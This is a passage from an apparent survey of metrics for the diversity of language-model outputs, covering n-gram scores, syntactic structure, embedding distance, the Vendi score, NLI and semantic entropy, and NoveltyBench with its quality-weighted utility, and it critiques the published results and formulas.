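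Some comparisons avoid this problem because the texts are about the same length. On XSum, FlanT5's summaries averaged 20.9 words and human-written ones averaged 21.0. FlanT5's summaries had a compression ratio of 2.67, compared with 2.28 for the human ones, so the model's wording was more repetitive.

Shaib and colleagues also cut all the summaries of each article to the length of the shortest, which changed the ranking. On CNN/DailyMail, StableLM wrote the longest summaries and had the highest compression ratio before the cut. Llama 2 had the highest afterward, when its ratio rose from 2.54 to 2.96. The paper does not explain the rise, but Llama 2 may have opened many summaries with the same words, which would take up a larger share of a shortened text.

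The compression ratio correlated moderately or strongly with most of the other n-gram scores, so reporting those as well adds little. Self-repetition correlated only moderately with the rest, and self-BLEU only weakly. Shaib and colleagues recommend reporting the compression ratio, the part-of-speech compression ratio, self-repetition and self-BLEU, always alongside average length.

The case for self-BLEU is the weakest of the four. A score can correlate weakly with others because it adds information or because it hardly varies. On CNN/DailyMail, self-BLEU was 0.002 or less for four of the six models and never rose above 0.05. Shaib and colleagues advised against a score based on BERTScore partly because it barely varied between sources.

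The low values probably reflect the test's design. Each model wrote one summary per article, and summaries of different news stories are unlikely to share many phrases. Sixteen answers to the same prompt are far more likely to share them, so self-BLEU may be more useful for response sets than this test suggests. The test also included no human judgments of diversity, so it can show which scores duplicate one another but not which of them match what readers notice.

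### Sentence structure

Guo and colleagues measured structure more directly. A parser labels each word in a sentence with its part of speech and links it to the word it depends on, forming a dependency tree. The Weisfeiler–Lehman graph kernel then compares the trees. It gives each word a new label that combines its current label with those of its neighbours, repeats this several times, and counts how many labels two trees have in common. Syntactic diversity is the average distance between pairs of trees. The four answers in Q have identical trees, so Q would score zero.

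Their benchmark covered six models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, including versions of Llama, Qwen and OLMo. For each of five tasks, they used 10,000 inputs and one output per input, so the scores measure variety across prompts. Three of the tasks show how much the comparison with people depends on the kind of writing. All scores are out of 100.

| Task | Word variety, people | Word variety, models | Structure, people | Structure, models |
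|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing a story | 59.0 | 52.3–56.9 | 65.4 | 52.6–58.1 |
| Next line of a dialogue | 40.3 | 40.7–50.5 | 72.0 | 60.2–69.9 |
| News summary | 59.0 | 61.8–65.6 | 46.3 | 33.9–56.9 |

People wrote more varied stories than any of the models, in both words and structure. But in dialogue, every model used more varied words than people. Guo and colleagues attribute this to the human dialogues, which were written for learners of English and keep to everyday topics. Human text is therefore a useful baseline only if its writers were as free as the model to say what they liked.

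Word variety and structural variety had a correlation of only 0.13, so neither predicts the other well. Tuning made words more varied but structures less varied. Guo and colleagues found a real-life version of set R when they tested OLMo at different points in its training. Word variety was exceptionally high before training began, when the model was producing random tokens, and dropped sharply by the first checkpoint.

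An average distance between trees does not show which structures a model fails to use. For stories, Guo and colleagues also measured how far the human and model structures overlapped. At least 99% of the structures in each model's stories fell within the human range, but the models covered between 35% (Llama) and 75% (Qwen) of the structures in the human stories. The models' stories lacked the pattern in "the cackling of the fire", which appeared in the human stories, and overused the pattern in "its feathers stained with blood".

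These two measures of structure can give conflicting results. Falcon had the lowest average distance of the six models on stories but covered 75% of human structures, almost as many as Qwen. A model can use a wide range of structures but rely on a few of them most of the time, which lowers its average distance but not its coverage.

### Where lexical scores are useful

These scores are good at finding boilerplate. In Shaib and colleagues' tests, *Unnatural Instructions*, a collection of training prompts written mostly by a language model, had a compression ratio of 4.19 and a self-repetition score of 9.9, compared with 2.58 and 2.9 for Dolly, another collection. Differences that large justify checking the text for repeated phrases. The compression ratio is especially practical because it is much faster to compute than self-BLEU and similar pairwise scores, which Shaib and colleagues estimated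 would take between 48 and 800 hours on about 50,000 instructions.

Scores of word and phrase variety can also detect small shifts in wording when the texts are similar in length. Shaib and colleagues rescored essays that people had written either alone, with the base model GPT-3, or with a tuned version of it. Average essay length in each group was between 370 and 375 words. The compression ratio was 2.90 for people writing alone, 2.94 with the base model and 3.06 with the tuned one.

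Long verbatim repeats are the most reliable evidence these methods provide. If 16 stories share an eight-word sentence, the model has repeated itself, even if the rest of each story is different. Shared short phrases are much weaker evidence, since the answers in set Q all contain "time is a" but express four different ideas. An absence of shared phrases is even weaker evidence of variety, since "Time flows past us like water" and "The years are a river" express the same idea with no words in common.

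## Scoring spread in meaning

Scores that compare meaning usually begin with an embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that represents a text. The list comes from an embedder, a neural network trained to give similar lists to texts with similar meanings. Researchers then measure how far apart the embeddings in a response set are.

### Average distance between pairs

We can picture an embedding as an arrow. The cosine of the angle between two arrows measures their similarity: it is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Cosine distance is 1 minus this similarity. For n answers with embeddings e₁ to eₙ, the mean pairwise distance is

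D = [2 / (n(n − 1))] × Σ [1 − cos(eᵢ, eⱼ)], summed over all pairs with i < j

The fraction in front divides the sum by the number of pairs, which is 120 for 16 answers.

The same rule turns any measure of similarity between two texts into a diversity score. For example, averaging BLEU over pairs of answers applies the rule to shared phrases. *One Model, Many Modes* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) defines diversity generally as the expected dissimilarity between two answers drawn independently from the same model.

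Papers use the names of these scores inconsistently. Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, surveyed 21 measures and found that "Remote-Clique" meant the sum of all distances in one paper and their mean in another. A version called IntDiv also counts each answer's distance from itself, which is zero, so four answers whose pairwise similarities are all 0.8 score 0.20 by the formula above and 0.15 by IntDiv.

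### The Vendi score

*The Vendi Score* (Friedman and Dieng, 2022) adapts a measure from ecology that expresses diversity as an effective number, which is the number of equally common, wholly different items that would give the same score. If species i makes up a share pᵢ of a population, the effective number of species is exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ), the exponential of the entropy. Four equally common species give an effective number of 4, while two species with shares of 75% and 25% give 1.75.

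That formula requires every animal to belong to exactly one species, whereas two answers can be partly alike. Friedman and Dieng therefore replaced the shares with numbers calculated from similarities:

1. Fill an n × n table, K, with the similarity of every pair of answers. The diagonal entries are 1, because each answer is identical to itself.
2. Divide every entry by n.
3. Find the eigenvalues of the result, λ₁ to λₙ. Each one gives the share of the set that lies along one independent direction.
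4. Calculate exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ), counting 0 ln 0 as 0.

The eigenvalues can be used as shares because they are never negative and add up to 1. Three identical river metaphors and one wholly unrelated metaphor have eigenvalues of 0.75, 0.25, 0 and 0. Their score is 1.75, the same as for two species with shares of 0.75 and 0.25.

When every pair has the same similarity s, one eigenvalue is (1 + (n − 1)s)/n and the other n − 1 are each (1 − s)/n. For four answers, this gives:

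| Similarity of every pair | Eigenvalues | Vendi score | Mean distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.85, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 | 1.80 | 0.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.475, 0.175, 0.175, 0.175 | 3.56 | 0.7 |
| 0 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 4 | 1 |

These similarities are illustrative and do not come from an embedder.

The Vendi score cannot exceed the number of answers, so researchers should compare sets of equal size. They also need to state the similarity function, because it determines whether the score measures wording or meaning. Friedman and Dieng measured wording when they scored sets of five image captions by their shared phrases. Captions that people wrote scored 4.88, and captions from beam search scored about 3.

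### What an average hides

Suppose a model answers "Time is a river" twice and "Time is a thief" twice, and the two metaphors have a similarity of 0.4. Two of the six pairs have a distance of 0 and four have a distance of 0.6, so the mean distance is 0.4. Another model gives four different metaphors, and every pair has a similarity of 0.6, so its mean distance is also 0.4. Other scores distinguish the two sets.

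| Score | Two metaphors, each given twice | Four evenly spaced metaphors |
|---|---|---|
| Mean pairwise distance | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Vendi score | 1.84 | 2.56 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0 | 0.40 |
| Cluster inertia, two clusters | 0 | 0.80 |

Nearest-neighbour distance, also called Chamfer distance, is the average distance from each answer to the answer closest to it. Cluster inertia is the sum of the squared distances from each embedding to the centre of its cluster, after the embeddings are sorted into a chosen number of clusters.

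The average distance can even be higher for the more repetitive set. In *Measuring Diversity*, Mironov and Prokhorenkova (2024) placed 16 points in a square. The average distance between points was 0.91 with four piled in each corner, but 0.71 with the points spread evenly. Training a model to maximise this average could therefore teach it to alternate between a few extreme answers. Friedman and Dieng found a real case among programs that generate molecules. One program was among the most diverse by average distance, but the Vendi score ranked it last because its output contained clusters of identical or nearly identical molecules.

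Su and colleagues tested this more widely with sets of 10,000 Wikipedia sentences. They varied the number of topics, how evenly the sentences covered them, or how unrelated the topics were, and checked whether each measure put the sets in the right order. Mean distance did about half as well as it had on simulated data. The average rank correlation with the right order was 0.77 for the Vendi score, 0.82 for nearest-neighbour distance and 0.85 for cluster inertia. Su and colleagues advise against using mean distance. That may be too strong for response sets, since 16 answers to one prompt are very different from 10,000 sentences on many topics. Mean distance also has the advantage of not depending on sample size, though it should not be the only score.

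The alternatives have faults too. Cluster inertia depends on the number of clusters, and with four clusters it would be 0 for both sets in the table. Nearest-neighbour distance penalises duplicates too heavily. Mironov and Prokhorenkova show that eight different points, each with one exact copy, score lower than a set in which 15 of 16 points coincide. They also moved one of three points away from the other two and found that the Vendi score fell from 1.94 to 1.92. They required a measure to rise whenever a distance grows, to add less for a duplicate than for a new item, and to change smoothly. No existing measure they examined met all three requirements.

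Cluster counts are no more stable. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) re-examined the claim by Jiang and colleagues that metaphors about time form two groups. They used 2,150 answers from 43 of that study's models, a different selection from the 25 in the original plot. One clustering method found more than 40 clusters, another found 5 and a third suggested 4. They then had a language model label what each answer compared time to, without using embeddings. By these labels, 90.2% of answers compared time to a river, 4.5% to a thief and 3.3% to weaving. The answers were highly concentrated, as Jiang and colleagues had reported, but around one main image rather than two.

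### Magnitude

Magnitude measures the effective number of points at different levels of detail. *Metric Space Magnitude for Evaluating the Diversity of Latent Representations*, by Limbeck, Andreeva and colleagues, multiplies every distance d by a scale t, converts it to a similarity of exp(−td), and adds up the entries of the inverse of the similarity matrix. For two answers, the magnitude is 2/(1 + exp(−td)). If they are 0.3 apart, this is about 1.15 at t = 1 and 1.91 at t = 10, so they count as nearly one point at the coarse scale and nearly two at the fine one. The area under the curve of magnitude against scale gives a single score.

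Limbeck and colleagues criticise the Vendi score because adding a duplicate can change it, whereas magnitude counts duplicates once. But repeats matter when measuring mode collapse. A model that answers "river" 15 times and "thief" once would have the same magnitude as one that gives each answer eight times.

### Contradiction and entailment

Embeddings can place opposite opinions close together, since "You should buy the house" and "You should not buy the house" share a topic and nearly all their words. Natural language inference (NLI) classifiers test for contradiction more directly. They label a pair of sentences as entailment (the first implies the second), contradiction, or neutral (neither).

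*Semantic Diversity in Dialogue with Natural Language Inference* (Stasaski and Hearst, 2022) uses such a classifier to score sets of chatbot replies. The classifier compares every pair of replies in both directions, because "I own a red car" implies "I own a car" but not the reverse. Each contradiction adds 1, each entailment subtracts 1 and each neutral result adds 0. Three replies produce six comparisons, so a set with two contradictions, three neutral results and one entailment scores 1. A variant weights each result by the classifier's confidence. Because the score is a sum, its possible range grows with the number of comparisons, which rises from 20 for 5 replies to 240 for 16.

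The method suits opinions and advice better than metaphors. "Time is a thief" does not contradict "Time is a river", so an accurate classifier would label every pair in set Q neutral, and the set would score 0. The nonsense in set R would probably score 0 too. Set P would score below 0 if its rewordings implied one another, so the method could still detect repetition. Stasaski and Hearst tried counting neutral pairs as diverse, which would raise set Q's score, but this variant was much worse at detecting differences in meaning between human-written replies.

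NLI and embedding distance can disagree on real outputs. Karouzos and colleagues tested Olmo 3 on PRISM, a set of prompts that includes contested topics. The version that reasons before answering gave answers that were 78% closer together than the base model's, yet contradictions between them still outnumbered entailments. The researchers could not tell whether the model had expressed several viewpoints in similar language or had been inconsistent.

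On school mathematics, contradictions suggest that some answers are wrong. When Karouzos and colleagues suppressed the model's reasoning, embedding distance did not change, but the NLI score rose from 0.70 to 0.87 and accuracy fell. They attribute the rise to a greater variety of wrong answers.

### Changing the embedder

The choice of embedder determines what kind of variety a score measures, as the documentation for *emb-diversity* (2026), a software package with 22 such measures, explains. When Su and colleagues used an embedder trained to represent writing style, their measures could not detect differences in topic. Results also varied among embedders trained to represent meaning. With MiniLM, mean distance was poor at detecting both the number of topics and how evenly sentences covered them. With Qwen3, it was reasonable at both, and with E5, it was good at detecting evenness but poor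 at detecting the number of topics.

Large differences can persist when the embedder changes. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) compared each model's repeated answers with answers from different people in 13 languages. With the embedder BGE-M3, the model's answers were more alike than the people's in 285 of 299 combinations of model and language. Overlap in four-character strings, which needs no embedder, gave the same direction of difference as the study's main embedder in 97.7% of combinations. The sizes of the differences matched less closely, with a rank correlation of 0.71. A second embedder is therefore a useful check on whether one model is more varied than another, especially when their scores are close.

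### Shared topics and narrow ranges

Answers to the same prompt share a topic, which makes their embeddings similar even when their ideas differ. Schaeffer and colleagues measured this with text-embedding-3-small, the embedder Jiang and colleagues used. Answers to different prompts had a median similarity of about 0.11. Answers that gave different ideas for the same prompt had a median of 0.70 when a language model identified the ideas, and 0.72 when a clustering program did.

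This makes fixed thresholds hard to interpret. Jiang and colleagues treated a similarity above 0.8 as a sign of convergence and found that 61% of pairs exceeded it, even with a sampling method intended to add variety. Schaeffer and colleagues found that 20% to 32% of pairs with different ideas also exceeded 0.8, so passing that threshold doesn't show that two answers express the same idea. Repetition remains a plausible explanation for much of the difference between these rates. The comparison relies on answers from models, whose shared style may have raised the similarity between different ideas.

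The narrow range also affects the Vendi score. If four metaphors expressed four different ideas but every pair had a similarity of 0.70, the score would be only 2.18. The score's "effective number" counts wholly dissimilar embeddings, so it can be much lower than the number of ideas a reader would find.

Raw scores from different studies are not comparable for the same reason. Karouzos and colleagues measured an average distance of about 0.20 between stories from tuned Olmo 3 models, using the embedder all-mpnet-base-v2. Schaeffer and colleagues measured almost the same distance, 0.195, between metaphors from 15 other models, using text-embedding-3-small. The stories and metaphors were not necessarily equally varied. A score is easier to interpret if researchers also report, for the same embedder and prompt, the distance between rewordings of one idea and the distance between answers with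 different ideas.

### Style and length

Changes in style can affect embedding distance more than differences in content do. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, studied correct solutions to mathematics problems. Small changes to wording or notation, such as writing y = mx + b as mx − y + b = 0, moved solutions that used the same approach further apart than unedited solutions that used different approaches. Material common to most solutions, such as the restated problem, also hid real differences. Embedding distance could usually distinguish one approach from two, but was much less reliable at distinguishing two from three.

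Creative writing may have the same problem. Schaeffer and colleagues asked models to write metaphors in the role of a poet known for startling imagery. Effective rank, a close relative of the Vendi score, rose from 43.7 to 120.2 across all the models' answers. The effective number of ideas, as labelled by a language model, rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance. The labelling model also left many more of the poetic answers unclassified, so the test may have missed some new ideas.

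Length seems to matter less for embedding distance than for word counts. In *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, capping answer length reduced the gap in similarity between models and people only from 0.143 to 0.134. In Schaeffer and colleagues' test, the prompt that increased spread most produced the shortest answers. But embedders have input limits. By default, all-mpnet-base-v2 ignores everything after 384 tokens, so two stories that diverge only after that point receive the same embedding.

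### Unfamiliar text and noise

An embedder may also represent text poorly if the text is unlike its training data. Computer code is an obvious case, and Karouzos and colleagues added an embedder made for code when they scored programming tasks. Little direct evidence shows how much this matters. Lee and colleagues found the same weakness in mathematics with several embedders, so unfamiliar notation may not be the main cause there. Su and colleagues tested only single sentences from Wikipedia, so their rankings may not hold for stories or for the stray worksheet exercises that a base model sometimes writes.

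There is clearer evidence that nonsense can raise these scores. In *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation*, Zhang, Peng and Bollegala (2025) had GPT-4-turbo write sets of four sentences using the same few words, such as "dog", "walk" and "park". The average embedding-distance score was 26.8 for ordinary sets and 42.0 for sets of deliberately nonsensical sentences. Nearest-neighbour distance rose from 20.1 to 35.2. Shuffling all the words in the ordinary sentences destroyed their meaning but raised the embedding-distance score slightly, to 27.6.

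Friedman and Dieng warn that random noise can get a high Vendi score, so the score needs a separate measure of quality beside it.

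## Counting distinct ideas and discounting poor outputs

Embedding scores measure how far apart the answers in a set are, but someone asking for ideas usually wants to know how many different ideas the set contains. A more direct method groups the answers by idea and counts the groups. Set P, which describes time as flowing water four times, should form one group, while set Q, which compares time to a thief, a river, a debt and a loom, should form four. The nonsense in set R could also form four groups, so quality must be measured as well.

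### Sorting answers into groups

Most methods build the groups one answer at a time. The first answer starts a group. A judge compares each later answer with one member of every existing group. The answer joins the first group it matches or, if it matches none, starts a new one. The judge may be a small trained classifier or a large language model.

Ten answers take 9 comparisons if they all share one idea and 45 if every idea is different. Fifty answers take at most 1,225. A language model can do this with less work by reading each answer once and naming its idea, which is how Schaeffer and colleagues relabelled the metaphors about time. Fifty answers then take 50 readings, but the names have to be consistent. If the model labels one answer "river" and another "flowing water", the count of distinct ideas is too high until someone merges the labels.

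The order of the answers can change the number of groups. For example, a judge could reasonably match "Time is a river that steals from its banks" with either "Time is a river" or "Time is a thief". If the river and the thief come first, they form two groups and the mixed answer joins one of them. If the mixed answer comes first, the river joins it, and the thief joins too if the judge happens to compare it with the mixed answer, which leaves one group. Repeating the sorting in several random orders shows how much the order affects a score.

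### Semantic entropy

A count gives a group of nine answers the same weight as a group of one. Two models may each produce two ideas in ten answers, but a user will meet both ideas much sooner if they are split five and five than if they are split nine and one. Semantic entropy takes the sizes into account. Kuhn and colleagues introduced it in 2023, Farquhar and colleagues used it in 2024 to detect when a model is inventing facts, and Tan, Choy and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks*, adapted it to measure creativity. The calculation has four steps:

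1. Sample several answers to the prompt.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other, according to an NLI classifier.
3. Find each answer's probability by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. Add these up within each group, then rescale the totals so that they sum to 1.
4. Calculate −Σ P(c) ln P(c), where P(c) is the probability of group c.

An even split between two ideas has an entropy of 0.69, and a split of 90% to 10% has an entropy of 0.33. Taking the exponential turns these into effective numbers of ideas, 2 and 1.4. For the base model that compares time to a river, a thief and a loom with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, the effective number is 2.5. For the tuned model, with probabilities of 95%, 4% and 1%, it is 1.3.

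Step 3 gives too little weight to groups of longer answers. If every token has a probability of one-half, an answer 20 tokens longer than another is about a million times less probable, so its group barely counts. Using each group's share of the sampled answers instead of its summed probability avoids this, and also works when users can't see a model's token probabilities. With ten answers, the resulting entropy cannot exceed ln 10, or about 2.3.

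Mutual implication is a strict test. Two stories with the same plot but different character names do not imply each other, so they form two groups, although functional equivalence would put them in one. Almost any detail that appears in only one story breaks mutual implication, so ten long stories could score close to the maximum even if they were very similar. The test works better for short answers. An accurate classifier would probably put set P in one group and sets Q and R in four groups each, giving P a score of 0 and Q and R both 1.39.

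Tan and colleagues interpret high entropy on an open question as breadth, whereas on a factual question it suggests that the model does not know the answer. They tested 300 problems in each of three areas: practical problems with everyday objects, research ideas and stories. The models wrote each solution in steps, and the researchers sampled ten continuations at every step. The entropy score therefore describes the options a model had along one path, which may differ from the variety among ten complete solutions. It agreed with people's judgements of breadth slightly better than embedding similarity did. An incoherent model could also score highly, so a panel of language-model judges rated the finished solutions separately.

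### NoveltyBench

Zhang and colleagues built NoveltyBench around functional equivalence, their test of whether a second answer adds anything for the user. The benchmark has 1,100 prompts. The researchers wrote 100 of them, covering random choices, factual questions with many right answers ("List a capital city in Africa"), creative writing and opinions. The other 1,000 come from WildChat, a collection of a million real ChatGPT conversations. The researchers removed inappropriate prompts, reduced the share from a few heavy users and had GPT-4o select prompts that invite varied answers. They labelled 100 prompts by hand and agreed with GPT-4o on 85. Some of the selected prompts are doubtful. For example, one asks for an introduction to auditing as a research method in social science, where a user would probably care more about whether the answer is accurate than whether it differs from the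 previous one.

To build the judge, the researchers labelled 1,100 pairs of answers as equivalent or different. They used 1,000 pairs to train a classifier based on DeBERTa, a small language model, and kept 100 for testing. The classifier did better than BLEU, BERTScore and fine-tuned OpenAI models. The paper gives the classifier's accuracy as 79% in the main text and 71% in an appendix.

Errors of this size can raise low counts and lower high ones. If the classifier got one comparison in five wrong at random, ten answers with the same idea would form 2.0 groups on average, and ten with different ideas would form only 5.5. The second distortion is larger because a new idea is missed if it falsely matches any existing group. Real errors must distort the count less than this, since at least two of the models tested averaged more than 5.5 groups. The real errors probably occur mostly on borderline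 pairs.

The classifier's input is also limited to 512 tokens, fewer than many stories contain, as Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*. They trained a replacement on the same labelled pairs with a limit of 8,192 tokens.

The basic score, distinct_k, is the number of groups among k answers. The main results use ten answers at a temperature of 1, so the highest possible score is 10. On some prompts, an ideal model should score less. If a model chose evenly among 20 answers, as it should when asked to roll a 20-sided die, ten draws would contain on average

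20 × (1 − 0.95¹⁰) = 8.03

different answers. A model that scored 10 every time would be avoiding repeats, and a die does not do that.

Counting distinct outputs can also miss a bias. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, GPT-4o simulated five rolls of a 20-sided die and gave 14, 17, 15, 17 and 13. That is four distinct numbers, close to the average of 4.5 for a fair die. But five fair rolls would all fall within a span of five numbers only about 1% of the time.

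### Adding quality to the count

The benchmark's other score, utility_k, gives credit for the quality of each new idea and none for repeats:

utility_k = (1 − p)/(1 − pᵏ) × Σ pⁱ⁻¹ × newᵢ × uᵢ

Here uᵢ is the quality of answer i on a scale from 1 to 10, and newᵢ is 1 if the answer starts a new group and 0 otherwise. The patience, p, is the probability that a user who has read one answer asks for another. Zhang and colleagues set it to 0.8, so a user would read five answers on average if there were no limit. The fraction at the front makes the weights add up to 1.

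For four answers, the weights are about 0.34, 0.27, 0.22 and 0.17. Suppose every answer in P has a quality of 8, every answer in Q has 6 and every answer in R has 1.

| Set | Assumed quality | distinct_4 | utility_4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 8 | 1 | 2.7 |
| Q | 6 | 4 | 6.0 |
| R | 1 | 4 | 1.0 |

Q ranks first, ahead of both the repetitive set and the nonsense set, R. The table assumes that the classifier would put R's answers in four groups. Under a strict reading of functional equivalence, they belong in one group, because a user who has seen one nonsense answer gains nothing from another. R's utility would then be 0.3, and the ranking would not change.

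The value of p is an assumption about users, and it can change which model scores best. At p = 0, only the first answer counts, and the larger models in the Llama and Gemma families scored best. As p rose, their utility fell faster than the smaller models' did. Even at p = 0.8, the first five of ten answers carry 75% of the weight. At that value, a model that repeated one perfect answer ten times would score 2.2 out of 10.

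### Twenty models and eight people

Zhang and colleagues tested 20 tuned models on their benchmark, NoveltyBench. Its online leaderboard gives GPT-4o mini 3.65 distinct answers, while the revised paper gives 2.65, and the leaderboard's other counts are also exactly one higher. The lower figures are probably right, because a rerun in Inspect Evals, a collection of tests maintained with the UK government, produced 2.62 for GPT-4o mini in December 2025. Twelve of the 20 models show the main patterns.

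| Model | Distinct answers in 10, leaderboard | Distinct answers in 10, revised | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 7.74 | 6.74 | 2.81 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6.10 | 5.10 | 3.24 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.24 | 5.24 | 3.76 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.49 | 2.49 | 2.87 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 4.20 | 3.20 | 3.39 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 6.66 | 5.66 | 4.63 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.25 | 3.25 | 3.93 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 4.03 | 3.03 | 3.77 |
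| GPT-4o | 3.88 | 2.88 | 3.27 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 3.25 | 2.25 | 2.64 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 3.04 | 2.04 | 2.67 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.76 | 1.76 | 2.36 |

Llama 3.2 1B gave the most distinct answers, but its utility was below GPT-4o's because many of those answers were poor. Gemma 2 2B had the highest utility of all 20 models. Smaller models were generally more varied than larger ones from the same family, with exceptions such as Llama 405B scoring above Llama 70B. The Llama models come from three releases with different tuning, so size is not the only difference between them.

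These scores date from March 2025, and published results for newer models are scattered. *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* (2026) lists NoveltyBench utilities for older Claude and Gemini models but not for Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. Xu and Zhang ran the 100 hand-written prompts on the Qwen3 family in reasoning mode and found that the share of distinct answers did not decline steadily with size. It was 29% for the 8B model, 26% for the 14B and 35% for the 32B. These figures come from 15 answers at a temperature of 0.6, so they are not comparable with those in the table.

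For a human baseline, eight of the benchmark's authors answered the 100 hand-written prompts. Their answers were more varied than those of Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Pro, each sampled eight times. For example, when asked for the best car to get in 2023, the eight people named eight different cars, while all five of the GPT-4o answers printed in the paper named the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid. A broader group of people would probably have varied more, since all eight worked or studied at one institution.

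Rewording the prompt or telling the models to be original closed little of the gap. In-context regeneration, which keeps the previous answers in the conversation and asks for a different one each time, closed nearly all of it. All three models then roughly matched the eight people in variety, and GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Pro exceeded them in utility. The models can therefore produce many more ideas than they offer when each request starts a new conversation. This helps a user who keeps asking, but users who each ask once will still mostly get the same answer.

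The utility comparison may favour the models. The people often wrote bare answers, such as "Greg" for a horse's name, whereas GPT-4o explained its choices in full sentences. A reward model trained on preferences between chatbot replies could score both the idea and the explanation.

### Diversity among valid programs

A metric can ignore every output that falls below a minimum standard, rather than weighting each idea by its quality. Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, call this measure effective semantic diversity. They tested it mainly on computer programs, because running a program can show whether it works and whether it does the same thing as another, without a language model as judge.

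The prompts come from 108 programming competition problems with the task removed, leaving only a description of the input, an example and the name of the function to write. For example, one prompt describes lists of four real numbers, and the model can write any function that processes them. A program is valid if it runs without error and returns something for every test input. Two valid programs are equivalent if they return the same outputs on all the test inputs. The score is the number of valid programs, counting equivalent ones once, divided by the 32 programs sampled per prompt.

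This is a low standard of quality, because a function that always returns 1 and a function that always returns 2 are both valid and count as different. The equivalence test has a milder fault, because two programs that differ only on untested inputs count as the same.

The researchers also used 100 story prompts. GPT-4.1 mini rated each story's quality, V, from 0 to 1, and the similarity of two stories, Sim, on the same scale. The effective distance between stories a and b is

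V(a) × V(b) × (1 − Sim(a, b))

The experiments compared Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 base models with tuned versions, including the openly documented Tulu models. The table gives the difference in diversity as Cohen's d, the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.8 is large. A positive number means the model named second was more diverse. The unadjusted scores ignore quality and use embedding distance for code and the judge's ratings of dissimilarity for stories.

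| Comparison | Code, unadjusted | Code, effective | Stories, unadjusted | Stories, effective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base and SFT | −0.42 | 1.36 | −2.61 | 1.66 |
| Base and DPO | −2.37 | 1.10 | −4.27 | 0.89 |
| Base and reinforcement learning | −2.12 | 1.54 | −5.68 | 3.91 |
| SFT and DPO | −1.52 | 0.39 | −1.61 | 0.96 |
| SFT and reinforcement learning | −2.29 | 2.49 | −4.67 | 2.76 |

Every stage of tuning appears to reduce diversity if output quality is ignored. When quality is taken into account, every stage appears to increase diversity, although two of the differences for code (−0.42 and 0.39) could be due to chance. Larger models also had slightly more effective diversity than smaller ones, the opposite of the usual pattern in NoveltyBench's counts.

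The gain for code came from writing more valid programs. When Shypula and colleagues compared only valid programs, the models tuned by reinforcement learning were much less varied than the SFT models (d = −3.12). Suppose an SFT model writes 8 valid programs in 32 attempts, all different, while a model tuned by reinforcement learning writes 20 valid programs of 12 kinds in the same number of attempts. The second model produces more distinct valid programs, 12 against 8, but 8 of its 20 valid programs are repeats. The number of distinct valid programs is the relevant measure for someone with a fixed number of attempts, while someone who can keep sampling until there are enough valid programs should care more about how varied those programs are.

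### Where a formula can mislead

Comparing only valid programs requires a score that does not depend on sample size, because models differ in how many valid programs they write. Shypula and colleagues therefore switched to an average over pairs. Their formula gives a pair 0 if both programs are invalid or if both are valid and equivalent, and 1 otherwise, including when only one program is valid. If a model writes 16 identical valid programs and 16 invalid ones, 256 of the 496 pairs are mixed, so the score is 256/496, or 0.52. Dividing the number of different valid programs by the total number of programs gives 1/32, or 0.03.

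The fault probably did not affect the published results. The researchers used the simple count in most experiments and needed the pairwise formula only for the valid programs, which form no mixed pairs. Anyone applying the formula to a full response set should give mixed pairs a score of 0.

The formula for stories avoids that problem, but it counts quality twice, once for each story in the pair. In the paper's appendix, stories written from a plain prompt by the Llama 3.1 8B base model averaged 0.32 for quality and 0.70 for unadjusted distance. Those by Tulu 3 8B, which was tuned by reinforcement learning, averaged 0.91 and 0.25. Multiplying distance by quality squared gives about 0.07 for the base model and about 0.2 for the tuned one, whereas multiplying by quality once gives about 0.22 for both. These products of averages only approximate the real calculation, but they suggest that the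 tuned model's lead depends on how heavily the formula weights quality.

The raw story scores in the appendix also fit the published summary poorly. The summary reports a large advantage for reinforcement learning over SFT, but the two score about the same in the appendix. With the plain prompt, the 70B SFT model scored 22.8 and its reinforcement learning counterpart scored 16.0. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 6.0, while its base model scored 9.9. The code results are therefore stronger evidence than the story results that tuning increases effective diversity.

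The choice of a minimum quality score can also change which model appears more diverse. Suppose a base model gives ten different answers, six of which score at least 5 for quality and two at least 7. A tuned model gives three different answers, all scoring above 7. The base model has more acceptable answers if the minimum is 5 (six against three) but fewer if it is 7 (two against three). A study that uses a minimum should report results for several values, unless the task has a natural one, such as whether a program runs.

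### Bias in the judges of quality

Replacing the reward model can change a score as much as replacing the language model being tested. When Inspect Evals reran Zhang and colleagues' benchmark with a smaller reward model, GPT-4o mini produced almost the same number of distinct answers as in the original paper, but its utility score was 3.55 instead of 3.11. On the original leaderboard, a difference of that size separates GPT-4o mini from Claude 3 Opus.

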